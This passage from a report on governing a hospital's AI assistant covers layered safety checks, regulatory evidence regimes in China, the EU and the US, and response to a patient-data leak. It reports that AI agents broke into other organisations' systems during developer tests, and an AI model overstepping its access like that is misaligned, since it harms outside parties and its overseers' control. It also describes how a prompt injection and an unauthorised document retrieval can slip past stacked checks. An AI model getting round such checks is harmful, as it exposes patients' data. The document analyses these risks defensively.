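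The group can estimate the combined rate directly by sending invented messages through the whole process. With these figures, 1,000 ordinary messages would have a 1.7% chance of revealing any leak, compared with 81% for 1,000 messages with numbers written as words. Test messages are therefore more useful if several stages are likely to get them wrong, such as those with unusual spelling or in a minority language.

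The same problem affects defences against attacks on the running service. Darapaneni and colleagues modelled a direct injection, a malicious command that the user types, with invented detection rates. If the model refuses 60% of these attacks, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, then

$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 6\%$$

get through. They warn that two checks built from the same family of models can be fooled by the same input, and that both may be unable to read the same language. Adding more checks also doesn't help if none of them can detect the failure. In their model, every attempt to retrieve a document without permission gets past the model's own refusals and both classifiers. Only a permission check on the document itself stops it, and that check fails 2% of the time.

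### What other assessors ask to see

An assessor outside China would ask for different evidence. The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models mainly on their makers, which here means the supplier of the hospital's base model. A voluntary code of practice helps those makers comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

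NIST's generative AI profile is a voluntary US guide that suggests actions for 12 kinds of risk. ETSI EN 304 223, from a European standards body, has 13 principles for AI cybersecurity, grouped into five phases from design to the end of a system's life.

| Regime | Evidence about data and training | Evidence about the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Source and consent records, data audits, annotation logs | Output and refusal tests, monitoring logs, a new assessment after important updates |
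| EU AI Act and its code, for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | For the most advanced models, adversarial tests, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Suggested checks on data sources, privacy and suppliers | Suggested tests before release, for example for invented facts and bias, and incident records |
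| ETSI EN 304 223 | Records of data, models and prompts | Security tests, monitoring, secure disposal of data and models |

Only the Chinese standard sets pass marks for a model's output. Pass marks make audits easier to compare but also give providers a number to aim at. Under NIST's approach, the hospital can choose tests that suit its patients, but a careless provider can also choose easy ones. ETSI's standard is useful for checking keys, suppliers and disposal, but a system that meets it can still give bad medical advice.

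If the assistant counted as part of a regulated medical device, the EU's stricter rules for high-risk systems could apply to the hospital too. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed those rules until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products and until 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

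### Evidence about the early decisions

Batzolis and colleagues argue that regulators collect most of their evidence around deployment, although the choices that matter most come earlier, during data collection and training. Their count of provisions, described in the opening section, supports this. They also found no outside mechanism to check that the records are complete when a data team hands its work to the people who train the model.

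Their own description of that handover weakens the claim. It lists provenance records, bias assessments, consent documents and training data summaries that the data team has to produce under the EU AI Act, all of which are evidence about early decisions. They classify 10 of the 11 early provisions as shaping decisions, but a rule can both shape a decision and require proof of it. Their count also leaves out GB/T 45654-2025, which calls for a great deal of early evidence.

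Published reports support the claim better than the legal texts do. Reuel and colleagues scored evaluations from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about social impacts. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias or harmful output, but only the developer knows where the data came from and how the annotators worked. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

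The rules call for evidence about early decisions, but outsiders see little of it and can rarely check it. The public summary that the EU requires won't give them enough detail to do so. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, the law requires the summary to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. A hospital could learn from it what kinds of sources its base model was trained on, but not whether they included someone's medical records. To find that out, the hospital needs a contract that lets it ask the supplier, or an auditor with access to the data.

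### Enforcement in Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its AI Office, which supervises these companies, prefers to start with technical discussions and use the formal powers if the discussions aren't enough.

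The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, MLex reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The copyright questions are the clearest known use of the new powers on training data.

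In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether it can open them, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. No fine or recall over training data or harmful content had become public by then. The Commission's investigation of Grok's sexualised images falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

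Some evidence points to weak compliance in Europe. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described major developers' disclosures as vague and several companies as slow to meet the rules. The Commission could not yet fine anyone then, so companies may behave differently now. Limited staff could also slow enforcement. Forty people at the AI Office work on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one for each company that received a request in August.

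Besides doubting compliance in China, CSET wrote in the introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard that it was unclear how far anyone could enforce the stricter measures. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. They presumably thought they could meet it, although companies that help write a standard also have a reason to make it easy to meet.

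There is little public evidence that Chinese companies comply. Reuel and colleagues scored companies' public reporting on privacy out of 3, and DeepSeek averaged 0.8, while Baichuan and Z.ai scored zero. Low scores weren't limited to Chinese companies, since OpenAI averaged 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11. The researchers also finished their searches in October 2025, just before the standard took effect. Because they scored public reports rather than what companies submit to regulators, the scores don't show whether a company passed the official tests.

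### Responding to a leak

Suppose a patient reports that the assistant has given her a stranger's phone number. The group first has to contain the leak. Staff can block that number in replies within minutes, but other numbers may be leaking in the same way. If they can't quickly tell how the number leaked, they should switch the assistant off and direct patients to the clinics' phone lines.

They also have to preserve the records before anyone starts repairs. These include the conversation, the documents the assistant retrieved, and the exact versions of the model, instructions, filters and document index. Someone has to suspend the automatic deletion of the relevant logs. Deleting the stranger's number from the log right away would destroy evidence, so the group should restrict access to the log instead.

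Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a way to keep enough records without storing every conversation in full. The system keeps the structure of each request, including which passages it retrieved and which model version replied, but stores the text as a hash. It keeps the full text only if the output becomes a record, for example when someone relies on it for a decision, or if the system blocked the request or sent it for review. In the patient's case, the hash alone wouldn't show what she saw, so her own copy could be important.

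With these records, staff can work out which stage failed:

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The number was in the model's input | A fault in document permissions, the cache or the index | Correct the fault; retraining isn't needed |
| The number wasn't in the input, but a copy of the model saved before patient training also produces it | The base model memorised it | Block it, tell the supplier and consider another base model |
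| The number was in the cleaned messages, and only the later model produces it | Missed masking, followed by memorisation | Remove it from the data and retrain from the saved copy |
| The number is in none of these places | The model may have invented a number that belongs to someone | Stop the assistant from giving phone numbers outside an approved list |

A wrong dose in an answer needs a similar diagnosis. Darapaneni and colleagues first check whether the retrieved passages contained the information needed to answer the question. They attribute the error to retrieval if that information was missing, and to the model if it was present but the answer contradicts the passages. This rule identified the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated errors. In practice, another model usually judges the passages and answers, and its mistakes would lower that figure.

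Under the GDPR, the group must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it hasn't finished the diagnosis by then, it can send further details later. It must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high. To find them, staff search the stored replies for other patients' details. If the group keeps conversations for 30 days, it can search about three million of them but can't tell whom an older leak affected.

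Besides deleting the number from the training messages, the group has to trace any copies in the documents, the passages cut from them, their embeddings, cached answers and summaries. Deletion doesn't remove the number from the trained weights, and unlearning is too unreliable, so the group retrains from the model it saved before training on patient messages. Until the new model is ready, the group can run the saved one, which will probably give worse answers.

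The new model then goes through the whole assessment again, because a change that stops a leak may also cause more refusals. GB/T 45654-2025 requires a new assessment after important updates. It also allows a provider to improve the model using a bank of risky questions and then retest it. If the retest uses the same questions, the model may pass because it has learned the answers, without becoming safer, so the group should reserve some questions for the retest.

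Staff should also repeat the prompt that caused the leak. If it produced the number in 2% of attempts before the repair, an ineffective repair would have only about a 5% chance of producing no leaks in 150 attempts.

### What the group cannot undo

The patient who saw the number may remember it or have shared it. The number's owner can get a new one, with some inconvenience, but a person whose diagnosis leaked has no similar remedy.

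Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. If the group had shared its model for other hospitals to use, it could remove the download page and ask everyone to delete their copies, but it couldn't force strangers to comply or track down the new models they had built from it. A regulator that orders a recall has the same difficulty. Anyone with a copy can also query it as often as they like without appearing in the hospital's logs.

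The group can keep the weights on its own servers and give other hospitals access through an interface that it can switch off. If it wants to publish a model, it could publish one trained only on the web pages and public health material, without patient messages.
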